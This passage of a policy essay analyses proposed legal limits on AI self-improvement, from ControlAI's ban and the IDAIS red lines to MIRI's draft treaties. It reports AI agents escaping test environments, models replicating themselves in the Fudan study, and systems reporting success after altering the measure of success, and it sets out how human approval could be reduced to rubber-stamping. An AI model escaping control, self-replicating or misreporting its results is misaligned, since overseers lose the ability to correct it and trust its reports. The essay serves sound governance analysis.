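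Whether the AI's role in that case is major depends on what the drafter measures. It is minor if the measure is the share of the code or the working time saved, since an engineer could write the function in half an hour. It could be major if the measure is the effect on the finished model, but nobody would know until the runs had finished, so the engineer couldn't tell beforehand whether using the AI was legal. Claude's work on AMD chips gives the opposite result, because it saved a great deal of working time but didn't make the model that runs on the new chips any more capable.

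The critic also could not say how much an AI assistant has to speed up the work before its role is major. Many programmers let an assistant write a function and then edit it, when they could have written it themselves more slowly.

This question has become more pressing since 2024. Willison reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Spending is a poor measure of contribution, but researchers would not spend $600 a day on minor tasks such as correcting typos. Obeying a strict version of the rule in 2026 would require a laboratory to change how most of its researchers work, whereas in 2024 it would only have meant giving up a convenience.

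### What counts as a found system

To limit the policy's burden, ControlAI applies it only to "found systems", meaning AI systems that developers obtain by mathematical optimisation. It contrasts these with AIs or other code that people write.

To apply the definition, an official would first ask where a system's behaviour comes from. In a hand-written chess program, a programmer may have decided that a queen is worth nine pawns and typed that number in. The engineers behind a language model write the code for the network and for its training, but they do not choose the weights. Training typically starts with random weights, w, and measures the model's error on a set of examples, L(w). It then changes the weights again and again to reduce the error:

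w ← w − η∇L(w)

∇L(w) points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights the other way, and η sets the size of the step. After a very large number of steps, this procedure, called gradient descent, finds weights that work, although nobody can explain what most of them do. The distinction matters for safety because an engineer can read the chess program's rules but cannot predict a language model's behavior from its weights.

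The definition therefore exempts much of the software that helps build AI. Laboratories use hand-written programs to schedule training jobs, make code run faster and search for hyperparameters. Some of these programs run for days unattended, and if the law simply banned "AIs improving AIs", a prosecutor could argue that a sophisticated search program was an AI. That argument fails under ControlAI's definition because a person wrote the program.

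But the definition has no minimum size, and a system's origin is a poor guide to how powerful it is. A spam filter with twenty weights fitted to old emails is a found system, and so is a credit score formula if a bank fitted it to data.

ControlAI's short explanation on the forum also leaves open whether the found system has to be the AI that gives the help, the AI that receives it, or both. If the help is major, the results would be as follows.

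| Case | If the helper must be found | If the improved system must be found | If both must be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hand-written program tunes a hand-written chess program | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A hand-written program picks the settings for a language model | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Claude rewrites the rules of a hand-written chess program | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
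| Claude writes the training code for the next Claude | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

ControlAI says it wants to spare human-written software, which suggests that at least the system doing the improving must be found rather than written by humans. Requiring both that system and the one it improves to be found is the narrowest rule that still covers the feedback loop, but a statute would have to state that requirement.

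Code written by an AI fits neither side of ControlAI's contrast, because it is neither a set of optimised weights nor the work of a person. Claude now writes most of the code that engineers at Anthropic add. Suppose that Copilot writes a hyperparameter search program, which then runs every night without any AI model running it. Ordinary software is then improving the model being trained. A drafter could cover this case by forbidding a found system to improve another "directly or through software that it has produced".

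### The dispute over cost

The critic mainly objected that no workable line separates major from minor help. Laboratories would have "extraordinary incentives" to press against whatever line a regulator drew, because the rule would restrict their basic work. The rule would therefore be either too strict for anyone to adopt or too weak to matter. The critic also doubted that the condition added much safety, since the risk of an intelligence explosion was disputed and other measures would do more against malicious actors. The critic preferred to keep the plan's other three conditions and rely more on rules that respond to dangers as they appear.

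In reply, ControlAI asked whether the condition still seemed too onerous given the found-systems definition, which it argued confined the policy to "a very small subset of all AI activities" and left "most innocuous software untouched". The critic replied that the policy would still be fairly onerous, because nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, run on weights found by gradient descent.

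ControlAI was counting activities, while its critic was counting systems. ChatGPT is a found system, but an office worker who uses it to draft a letter isn't improving any AI, so the ban would not affect her. Anthropic's short-lived restrictions on Claude Fable 5 offer some support for ControlAI's count. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company estimated that limiting help with frontier model development would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Because this is Anthropic's own estimate and the restrictions were aimed at outsiders, it is weak evidence of how much the ban would affect a frontier laboratory.

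The definition barely narrows the ban for such a laboratory, because both its coding agents and the models it builds are found systems. It also does not clarify "major role". ControlAI's reply addresses the worry about harmless software but not the objection that the rule would be unworkable where it matters most.

The definition also covers some work that ControlAI seems willing to allow. ControlAI told the US government in its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) that the country could safely build many current and future types of AI. Yet a hospital that had Claude write most of the training code for a small X-ray classifier would be using one found system to improve another. Limiting the definition to improvements of general-purpose models above a certain size would exempt the hospital but would add another threshold.

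A vague rule can still work. Laws against reckless driving set no exact speed, yet courts convict the worst drivers. A regulator could publish examples of permitted help and revise them every few months. Competition is a more serious problem, because a laboratory that interprets "major" strictly will fall behind one that interprets it loosely, and the loose interpretation may become standard practice before any court rules on it.

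The critic's doubts about an intelligence explosion have held up only in part. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) concluded that rapid progress towards fully automated AI R&D has empirical support, but that researchers understand less about how much acceleration and risk would follow. IFP supports some preparation, partly because it fears that a political backlash could otherwise lead to poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans. Salib argues that if self-improvement is less likely than is assumed in most models, regulators should give more attention to other risks from AI.

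Another critic, Gideon Daniel Giftson T, examined the plan as part of a 2025 policy contest. According to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research*, he also found vague definitions in it. He proposed a wider ban, a moratorium on developing general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up. This would avoid having to decide whether an AI's role was major, but would also stop research that people do without AI.

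ControlAI has since changed its wording. *The Direct Institutional Plan* calls for a ban on superintelligence precursors "such as automated AI research and hacking", and the group's British draft turns this approach into legal categories. A ban on automated research applies to the research process as a whole, so nobody has to classify each small use of AI, such as correcting a typo. The plan would also require companies to demonstrate, before running an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. Doubtful cases would then count against the developer. But it is hard to see how the maker of a general coding model could demonstrate that no customer will ever use it to write training code.

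### Ways around the wording

A laboratory could divide a major contribution into many minor ones. Suppose an AI system makes a series of changes that each look trivial because they make training only 0.5% more efficient. If the gains multiply, 200 changes make training about 2.7 times as efficient (1.005²⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7), and about 278 give the fourfold saving that Tom Brown of Anthropic uses as an example. Brown says the company's discoveries do build on one another in this way.

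A drafter could respond by counting everything AI systems contribute to a model over, say, twelve months. The laboratory would then have to record which changes came from an AI and how much each one helped. These records would be expensive and easy to dispute, because the benefit of one change often depends on the others. A simpler rule would presume that AI systems played a major role once they had written more than a fixed share of the training code, though a laboratory could stay under that limit by adding unnecessary human-written lines.

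Copying by hand takes even less effort. An engineer asks a model how to fix a training method, reads the answer and types it in. If the rule depends on who entered the code, the change counts as the engineer's work. If it depends on where the idea came from, the rule covers conversations as well as code, and an investigator would have to compare chat logs with later changes to the software. Even then, the engineer could have had the same idea independently.

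Hand copying would at least slow the loop down, which is one of ControlAI's aims, because someone who must retype ten thousand lines will not run many experiments in a day. But some of the most valuable suggestions are very short. A person can change one number in the settings of a training run in a few seconds, without understanding why the new number is better. The international red-line statements try to address this by requiring human approval.

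A laboratory could also have AI improve what is used to build and run the model, rather than the model itself. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* identifies three feedback loops that could lead to better AI. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, synthetic data, and methods that let a finished model use more computing power while it answers. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, and in the chip production loop, AI and robots manufacture more of them.

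A literal reading of "improving AIs" covers little of this beyond the training algorithms. A model that writes practice problems has produced text, which improves an AI only later, when somebody trains on it. A model that designs a faster chip has improved hardware. Better tools around a finished model don't change its weights, so a developer could deny that the model had improved.

Covering all of these routes would extend the rule far beyond AI laboratories. Forethought's chip technology loop includes design work at Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC and ASML, which builds chipmaking machines. A ban on AI help with chip design would affect phones and cars as well as data centres. Synthetic data is easier to regulate, because the developer who trains on it knows where it came from. A drafter could forbid training a frontier model on data that another model produced without close human direction,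 with an exception for filtering out dangerous material. However, AI-written text is now so widespread online that a developer who collects web pages will train on some of it unintentionally.

### Binding only the leading laboratory

ControlAI's ban would apply to every developer, whereas Jeremy Howard's proposal, which Willison quoted on 10 June 2026, would bar only the leading laboratory from using its own top model for frontier research. Howard wrote that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", and that giving everyone else access to the model would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power.

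The frontier could still advance under this rule. Suppose laboratory A's best model scores 100 on some test and laboratory B's scores 95. B uses A's model as a research assistant and builds one that scores 103. B must now stop using its new model for research, but A gains access to it and can then build a model that scores 106. The leader can also continue its own research with people and older models, since Howard's rule restricts only the top-ranked model.

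Progress might still be slower than it is today, because the leading laboratory would lose its best tool, or it might be faster, because every other laboratory would gain a better one. The result depends on whether the other laboratories have enough chips and staff to use the better tool.

The ranking would also be easy to manipulate. A laboratory could keep its strongest model unreleased, use it for research and sell a weaker one that ranked second. Howard's rule would therefore have to cover unreleased models, and an independent party would have to test them. The rule would also have to specify which test determines the ranking, because one model may lead in programming and another in mathematics.

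Howard's version has one practical advantage over the major-role test. It bars a particular model from a kind of work altogether, so nobody has to judge how much the model contributed. The laboratory could block the model from the relevant code and computers, and an inspector could check the access logs. A rule that applied to every developer could use the same method, although an engineer could still question the model on another machine and type in the answers.

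Howard wants self-improvement research to be open to as many people as possible. This conflicts with ControlAI's second reason for the ban, since anyone motivated to get past the limits on AI development would have access to the best research assistant available.

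## Making the line depend on human approval: the international red-line statements

ControlAI's ban on AIs improving AIs depends on how much of the work an AI did, which is hard to measure. Some scientists have proposed a condition that looks easier to check, which is whether a person approved the improvement. The best-known version comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of scientists from around the world. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award in computer science, proposed five red lines, or limits on AI that they wanted governments to treat as absolute.

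Under the first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system may "be able to copy or improve itself" without "explicit human approval and assistance". The red line also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The other four red lines concern power seeking, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception.

### The Beijing wording, phrase by phrase

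The words "be able to" make the red line a rule about capability, so a laboratory can breach it with a model that has never improved anything. But "able" could mean having the skill alone, or having both the skill and the access needed to use it. A model may have the skill to design a better training method but be unable to apply it because it cannot reach the chips or its own weights. The red line forbids such a model if "able" refers to skill alone, but if it also covers access, the laboratory can comply by keeping the model away from the training cluster. The reference to human assistance favours the second reading, since a system that needs a person to give it access cannot improve itself alone.

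**"Copy"** covers a rogue system spreading across the internet, and arguably also an agent that divides a long task among several instances of the same model. On that reading, a person would have to approve the agent's use of those instances too.

The phrase "improve itself" sets no minimum for how large an improvement must be, so it covers a system that fixes a bug in its own tools as well as one that retrains itself.

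The requirement of "explicit human approval" means that neither silence nor approval by another AI is enough. For example, the automated Claude reviewer that reads code changes at Anthropic could not approve an improvement. However, the scientists did not specify which human must approve. Someone who downloads a model's weights and tells the model to improve itself has approved explicitly, even if the developer and the government would both have refused.

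The words "and assistance" require more than a signature. The line in *A Narrow Path* depends on whether the AI had a major role, whereas this requirement depends on whether a person had any role. If supplying chips and starting the run count as assistance, every laboratory already complies. But if a person has to contribute ideas, a fully automated laboratory would break the rule even with a signature on every experiment.

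The extension to new systems covers the standard case of Claude working on the next Claude, which "itself" alone might miss. "Similar or greater abilities" also exempts the hospital that has Claude write training code for a small X-ray classifier, which can do far less than Claude. ControlAI's definition of found systems does not exempt it. But the extension misses an AI's improvements to another existing model, which is neither "itself" nor new. It is also unclear which abilities count, since a model specialized in AI research might be less able overall than the model that built it.

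### A system that always asks

The red line combines a capability wording with a human-approval condition, and a system that always seeks approval may still be able to act without it. Similarly, a bank clerk who has the only key to a safe may always ask the manager before opening it. A second clerk works with a safe that needs two keys, one of which the manager holds. Both clerks behave the same way, but only the first is able to open the safe without approval.

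An AI system with the skill and access to retrain itself breaches the red line as written, even if it reliably asks for human approval first. It would comply with a rule that covered only conduct.

| System | "Must not be able to improve itself without approval" | "Must not improve itself without approval" |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks the skill | Complies | Complies |
| Has the skill and free access, and always asks | Breaches | Complies |
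| Has the skill, but training needs a key that a person holds | Complies while the lock works | Complies |
| Has the skill and free access, and does not ask | Breaches | Breaches once it acts |

The third row is probably the most practical way to comply. A laboratory could set up its cluster to reject any training job that lacks a person's cryptographic signature, and an inspector could test this lock. The lock must also hold against the AI system it is meant to stop. OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in July 2026, and researchers reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed a closed test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A model good enough at hacking could therefore cross the line on self-improvement without learning anything new about AI research.

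Summaries of the Beijing statement tend to weaken or omit part of its rule, so a law drafted from one of them would differ from a law drafted from the statement itself. The research organisation FAR.AI, whose Safe AI Forum hosted the meeting, described the statement in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) as a call to prohibit systems that can "autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators". This keeps the limit on capability but reduces the requirement for human approval to the word "autonomously". *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, by Zeng, Guan and colleagues, keeps the requirement for human approval and assistance but leaves out "be able to", which turns the red line into a rule about how systems behave.

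Zeng and colleagues also criticise the five red lines as "somewhat ad hoc" and propose four of their own. They include self-improvement in a ban on AI systems independently researching technologies that do not benefit humanity, and they want strict human oversight at each stage of such research. This oversight is more demanding than a single approval, but their text would allow the research if it is "crucial for further AI development". A laboratory that automates AI research could say this of almost all its work.

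IDAIS puts the burden of proof on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. This helps a regulator who cannot test every model. But a developer would then have to prove that a system cannot improve itself unaided, and the system's failure to do so in a test doesn't prove that.

### The Fudan study: a red line declared crossed

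Nine months after the Beijing meeting, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed the part of the line that concerns copying. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, they tested two models whose weights anyone could download, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. They connected each model to software that let it plan and run commands on a computer, and told it to replicate itself. A trial succeeded if the model, without human help, had a separate, working copy of itself running by the end. Llama succeeded in five of its ten trials and Qwen in nine of its ten.

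Ten trials can show that something is possible, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it happens. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81% for Llama and from about 55% to nearly 100% for Qwen, so the study does not establish that Qwen was better at it.

The more serious objections are that the models' task was routine and that the researchers had asked them to do it. The files they needed were already on the machine, so they could copy themselves by moving files and starting a program, as system administrators often do. They did not have to steal weights from a guarded server, pay for computing power or hide from anyone. The study is evidence of a breach if the Beijing line concerns ability, but if the line concerns copying without approval, nobody breached it, because people had approved the copying and built the software that made it possible.

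In 2025 the Fudan team reported that 11 of 32 systems it tested could replicate themselves, including one based on a model with only 14 billion parameters. That year the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a more demanding set of tests that divides replication into steps such as obtaining weights, acquiring computing power and staying active. The models the institute tested could rent cloud computers and extract weights from weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running reliably. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. Models have become far more capable since, so that conclusion is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

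These results conflict less than they seem to, because "replication" can mean either copying files on one computer or surviving on the open internet. A statute would have to specify which ability it covers, the starting conditions, and the consequence of crossing the line. The Beijing statement calls for enforcement but established none, so the Fudan announcement obliged nobody to withdraw either model. A recall would have achieved little anyway, since people around the world already had the weights.

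Two members of the Fudan team, Xudong Pan and Min Yang, later co-wrote *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on safeguards for automated AI research that takes up the scientists' 2024 warnings.

### The Global Call and the missing superintelligence

In September 2025, the French Center for AI Safety and the policy nonprofit The Future Society launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. The call asks governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

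The call's organisers give examples of red lines in an FAQ, since the call doesn't list any. They have revised the FAQ since the launch, and they stress that the campaign endorses no specific line. One example would prohibit developing and deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers attribute this example to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but it differs from the Beijing wording in several ways.

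The Global Call's example applies to people who develop and deploy systems, so a prosecutor would have someone to charge. The word "significantly" exempts bug fixes, though a drafter would still have to decide how much improvement is significant. The example also replaces "approval and assistance" with "authorization", so a person could meet the requirement by signing off without contributing anything. It leaves out the extension to new systems. Read literally, it would not stop a model from building a more capable successor, because the model would not be improving itself.

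When the organisers announced the call on a forum, a reader complained that the most important red line, on superintelligence itself, was missing, and wondered whether they had avoided the subject to win signatures. The organisers replied that a red line also has to cover the precursors of superintelligence, which was why they had one on self-improvement. That is a reasonable argument for including self-improvement, but it doesn't explain why they left out superintelligence. The reply also relies heavily on an example that omits successors and that the campaign does not formally endorse.

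Laboratories already use AI to write code and run evaluations. If the line therefore applied only to fully autonomous improvement, a laboratory might stay within the rules, and lose little speed, by having a person approve the AI's decisions without really reviewing them.

A month after the Global Call, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It takes the opposite approach, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence and not mentioning self-improvement. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Hinton and Bengio signed this statement and the earlier two.

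The October statement therefore also has an approval condition, but it requires the agreement of scientists and the public rather than an employee. A laboratory would find that agreement much harder to fake, though somebody would have to decide how to measure scientific consensus and public support. The statement also leaves open whether automating AI research counts as developing superintelligence. A company that automated its research could say its goal was better office software and argue that the ban did not apply.

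### What China's standards body wrote

In China, a government-backed document now mentions recursive self-improvement by name. The document is the third version of a safety framework from TC260, the country's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI. TC260 released it on 14 September 2026 at the opening of a national cybersecurity week in Jinan (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026; Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). Earlier versions appeared in 2024 and 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already found growing concern in China about losing control of AI.

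According to the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" that includes "recursive self-improvement", and whether its speed and direction may exceed human anticipation and control "demands attention and vigilance". The English wording is as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that favours an international halt.

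This passage describes a trend and calls for monitoring it, but forbids nothing and sets no condition for approval. The framework is guidance, not law, though Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed for CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), expects regulators to use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. MIRI presents the passage as a sign that China is willing to cooperate. That reading is plausible, but the passage is weak evidence that Beijing would accept a ban.

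Chinese policy has human-approval conditions for agents in general. The Standard reports that rules issued in May 2026 call for users to keep the final say over what their agents do. An appendix to the new framework requires human sign-off for high-risk operations, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews. If training a more capable model counted as a high-risk operation, this requirement would come close to the Beijing red line. But inside a laboratory the "user" is one of its own researchers, so the developer would be approving its own work. China has also begun drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety, which could make such conditions binding.

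### One signature for a thousand experiments

Suppose an automated laboratory proposes 1,000 experiments a day and one employee has to approve them all. In an eight-hour day, she could spend about 29 seconds on each, or she could select them all and press "approve" once. Either way, a person has explicitly approved every experiment.

In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines at a closed meeting in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarizes ideas that found support there but does not represent a consensus. It warns that governments and companies are likely to claim that "superficial human oversight" is enough, citing the need to win a race against rival countries.

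Participants also discussed banning all systems that update their own weights in real time, with or without human approval. This would avoid arguments over approval, but it would also cover a spam filter that learns from each new email. It would not cover a laboratory where AI systems design the next model and train it separately, which is much closer to how companies work now.

A drafter who keeps the approval condition has to define what counts as approval. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* points out that most AI governance assumes a person who can observe, evaluate and intervene. Each of these abilities requires resources.

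The approver has to understand what the experiment changes and why. Only senior researchers can do this, their time is scarce, and much of what they read will come from the systems they are checking. Ma Xingjun, a researcher at Fudan who studies self-improving AI, told Zhang Jing (2026), in *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？*, that AI systems sometimes report success after altering the measure of success. He added that when the reports are too long to review, people can only ask the AI about them, and it is hard to know whether to trust the answer. IDAIS's red line on deception matters here because approval is a weak safeguard if the system has misled the approver. A laboratory could reduce the problem by storing the scoring rule and raw results where the systems cannot change them, but the approver would still have to read this material.

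If a careful review takes half an hour, one person can do 16 in a day, and reviewing 1,000 experiments in a day takes 63 people. A laboratory with one reviewer might instead have her check a random sample of 16. If ten of the 1,000 experiments should be refused, she has only about a 15% chance of seeing any of them. Sampling is better at catching frequent problems than a single dangerous experiment. A law could set a minimum review time or a maximum number of approvals per person. Either rule would be easy to audit, but the audit wouldn't show whether the reviewer was paying attention.

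An approver has little reason to stop research if her bonus depends on its speed or her manager can overrule her. National Law Review suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which has long required firms to name supervisors for their automated systems. A named supervisor can't blame the machine, but she may refuse too much, because she is punished for approving a dangerous experiment but not for blocking a useful one. An outside approver would be more independent, but would know less about the work and would see the company's trade secrets.

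**Approval per step or per project.** Suppose an AI system runs a project of 50 two-hour experiments, each depending on the result of the one before. Without human review, it finishes in just over four days. If a person reviews one result each working morning and approves the next experiment, the project takes ten weeks. Supporters of a slowdown may see that delay as the rule's main benefit, but it gives a company whose rival needs only one approval per project a strong reason to call its own whole project a single step. Approval per project avoids the delay, but the approver signs before anyone knows what the later experiments will be.

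A compromise is to let experiments run under a general approval and require a full review only when they reach a limit, such as a certain amount of computing power or a request for new permissions. This focuses human attention on the largest decisions, much as Anthropic's levels of automation separate tasks that Claude leads from tasks where it only helps. But a laboratory could keep each experiment just below the limit, as it could also split a major contribution into minor ones under ControlAI's rule.

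## Banning the research itself, whoever does it: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreements

The major-role test and the human-approval condition both require someone to distinguish a person's work from an AI's. MIRI's draft rules don't, because they restrict research by subject. They would forbid research into better ways to train general-purpose models, whether an engineer or an AI agent did it.

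The first of the two texts, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the book, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. In November 2025, four members of MIRI's technical governance team published the second, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper with a revised set of articles. The version in the 2026 conference proceedings leaves out the articles and refers readers to the full paper. The heading of its section on the reasons for the research ban has "prohibiting" where the full paper has "banning", but the argument in that section is nearly word for word the same.

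### Why limits on computing power are not enough

Both texts would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and cap further training of existing models at 10²³. Like the threshold for the American bill's pause, these limits weaken as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that level takes N₀ operations today, then after t years it takes

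N(t) = N₀ / 3ᵗ

The figure falls from 10²⁴ to 10²², the threshold for supervision, when 3ᵗ = 100, which takes about 4.2 years. Both texts let people keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need roughly two years to perform 10²⁴ operations but only a week to perform 10²². So in a little over four years, their owner could train a model as capable as the largest the rules permit today, in a week and without supervision.

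The threefold rate describes years in which thousands of researchers worked without restriction, so a ban would presumably slow it. But the paper also raises the risk of sudden jumps. It cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An agency can plan for a steady trend but may get little warning of a jump. The paper also raises the risk that some approach other than deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, might succeed with far fewer chips, in which case inspectors who watched only data centres would miss it.

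This is a good argument for restricting research if the halt has to last for decades, as MIRI thinks it may, but it is weaker for a short pause. Over two years, the steady trend amounts to a factor of nine. An agency could offset that by lowering its thresholds, though it would then have to find and monitor smaller groups of chips.

### Two definitions of restricted research

Both texts create a legal category called Restricted Research, but the category is much larger in the book's treaty than in the later agreement.

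| Subject | The book's treaty | Scher and colleagues' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Improvements that raise capability, or make it more efficient to develop, deploy or use AI | Improvements that "significantly" raise capability towards superintelligence, or "dramatically" cut the computation needed for development |
| Training outside large data centres | Distributed methods, and methods optimised for widely available or consumer hardware | Distributed methods that would enable superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods "specifically optimized to evade" the computing limits |
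| AI other than machine learning | All research | Research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Hardware | Advances in making AI-relevant chips, and better or more efficient AI chip designs | The same |
| Express exemption | None | Research on specific applications that does not advance general cognitive capabilities |

The stated purpose of the book's treaty is to stop research that advances the frontier or undermines the treaty, but it restricts any research that meets one of its listed conditions. It therefore restricts research that yields a small gain in efficiency, even if that gain poses no danger. Scher and colleagues restrict only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification. A researcher accused of breaking their rule could argue that her work did neither, and could base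 further arguments on the adverbs in the table.

The commentary on the agreement doesn't match this narrower wording. It says the prohibition has to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", and doesn't mention a dramatic saving. The agreement also keeps a long definition of "methods used to create frontier models", from network designs to data curation, that its research article no longer uses. The commentary may reflect the book's broader approach, but a drafter would have to choose between the two versions. Otherwise officials could apply the commentary's broader ban to a researcher who had complied with the article.

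The old definition excludes methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. The agreement's research article likewise refers to methods for *training* systems, so a laboratory could argue that building better tools around a finished model is allowed. But the commentary says the ban needs to cover algorithms used when a model runs, and acknowledges elsewhere that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better. The authors would have inspectors monitor such progress.

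The proposals also differ on AI that doesn't use machine learning. ControlAI limits its ban to found systems, which exempts hand-written software, whereas the book's treaty restricts all research into AI "paradigms beyond machine learning". The treaty defines AI to include programs that plan, so it could restrict work on hand-written software for planning delivery routes. The agreement's commentary mentions hand-written symbolic AI and brain-inspired AI as fields that officials might restrict later, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. That is a better rule, because it doesn't burden people working on systems with human-readable rules merely because those systems aren't neural networks.

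### Who decides what is banned

Both texts divide Restricted Research into Controlled Research, which governments must monitor and make available for review, and Banned Research, which they must prevent. Neither text assigns topics to these classes. An international Research Controls division would do that, answer researchers' questions, and revise the boundaries as the field changed.

Under the book's treaty, this division belongs to a new International Superintelligence Agency. If waiting would pose a security risk, the agency's head can change the boundaries of restricted research immediately. The change expires after 30 days unless a council of 15 states approves it by majority vote. Scher and colleagues keep the 30-day rule, but their council initially has only two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Either country could let an emergency restriction lapse, however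 dangerous the other thought the research was. Scher and colleagues chose this structure because they think no agreement can work without both countries.

The agreement also has a gap in its procedure for ordinary changes. The research article refers to Article III, which lists the articles whose technical definitions the agency may propose to change, but that list omits the research article. The book's list includes it. The omission may be a mistake, since Article III's emergency rule still mentions restricted research.

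Frequent updating helps the rule keep pace with the field, but it makes the law hard to follow. A doctoral student's project could become illegal overnight and legal again a month later. The British bill's precursors change more slowly, since a new accelerant needs Parliament's approval. A drafter could keep the emergency power and add a short grace period for people to stop work and report it without penalty.

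### Research that serves both safety and capability

Neither text exempts safety research from the research ban. The training articles come closest by letting the international agency authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, as well as for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Those exceptions lift the limits on computing power but don't explicitly make otherwise banned methods lawful. The book's treaty also lets member states fund research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside them), so its drafters clearly expect such work to continue.

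Scher and colleagues need alignment research to continue, because they suggest lifting the restrictions only when it has a years-long record of success. But much of this research is hard to separate from work on capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it to get systems to do what people want, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. The book's wording would restrict an equivalent discovery today because it improves what models can do. Under the agreement, the restriction would depend on whether the gain was significant and moved models towards superintelligence.

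Anthropic's project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one poses the same problem. A successful method would help people control systems more capable than themselves, but it could also train those systems better. Filtering dangerous chemistry out of training data is easier to classify. It changes how a developer builds a model but normally does not make the model more capable or cheaper to train, so neither definition should cover it.

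An exemption for research with a safety purpose would be easy to abuse, since a laboratory could describe almost any training method as a way to make models more reliable. Exempting named activities, such as testing existing models or studying their inner workings, would be clearer, although a discovery about why a model fails could still help someone build a better one. Officials could also use the Controlled class to let mixed projects go ahead and review the results before publication. Neither text promises this treatment, so a safety researcher would have to request it from the Research Controls division.

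MIRI's ban by subject has one advantage for safety work, because it would let AI agents run any project whose subject was lawful. ControlAI's British draft could forbid a harmless safety project because AI agents designed the experiments. Scher and colleagues still doubt that automated alignment research would make a short pause sufficient. They argue that early systems might be unable to solve the hard problems, and that people might have no good reason to trust them to try.

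### Efficiency, hardware and unexpected discoveries

A laboratory could describe a capability project as an attempt to save electricity. That might help it under the agreement, but not under the book's treaty, which expressly names efficiency. A discovery that cut training costs fourfold would presumably be "dramatic", whereas a 10% gain would not. Yet a 10% gain every month compounds to more than threefold in a year (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1), the same rate of progress that the authors give as a reason to restrict research. They call this the "fast grind", and the word "dramatically" could leave most of it unrestricted. One solution is to judge related improvements together, as a drafter might for the many minor contributions under ControlAI's rule.

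The agreement also refers only to the resources needed to *develop* a system. Research that halves the computing power needed to run a finished model would fall outside this wording, even though a laboratory could then run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips.

Both texts list hardware research separately, which makes it harder to pass off as something else. Scher and colleagues explain that more efficient chips use less power for the same work, which would make a data centre easier to hide. Both lists also include any advance in making "AI-relevant" chips, and the authors acknowledge that some of the same manufacturing processes produce smartphone chips. Under a literal reading, a better process developed for phones would be restricted research. The agreement's opening test might exempt it, but the chip items contain no qualifier like "significantly" to help an engineer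 judge where the limit lies.

The two texts differ more over small computers. Suppose a student finds a way to train language models on an old gaming PC. The book's treaty restricts her work because it concerns consumer hardware. The agreement would restrict it if she had specifically designed the method to evade the computing limits. It probably wouldn't if she used the PC only because she couldn't afford a better machine, though someone trying to evade the limits could claim the same thing.

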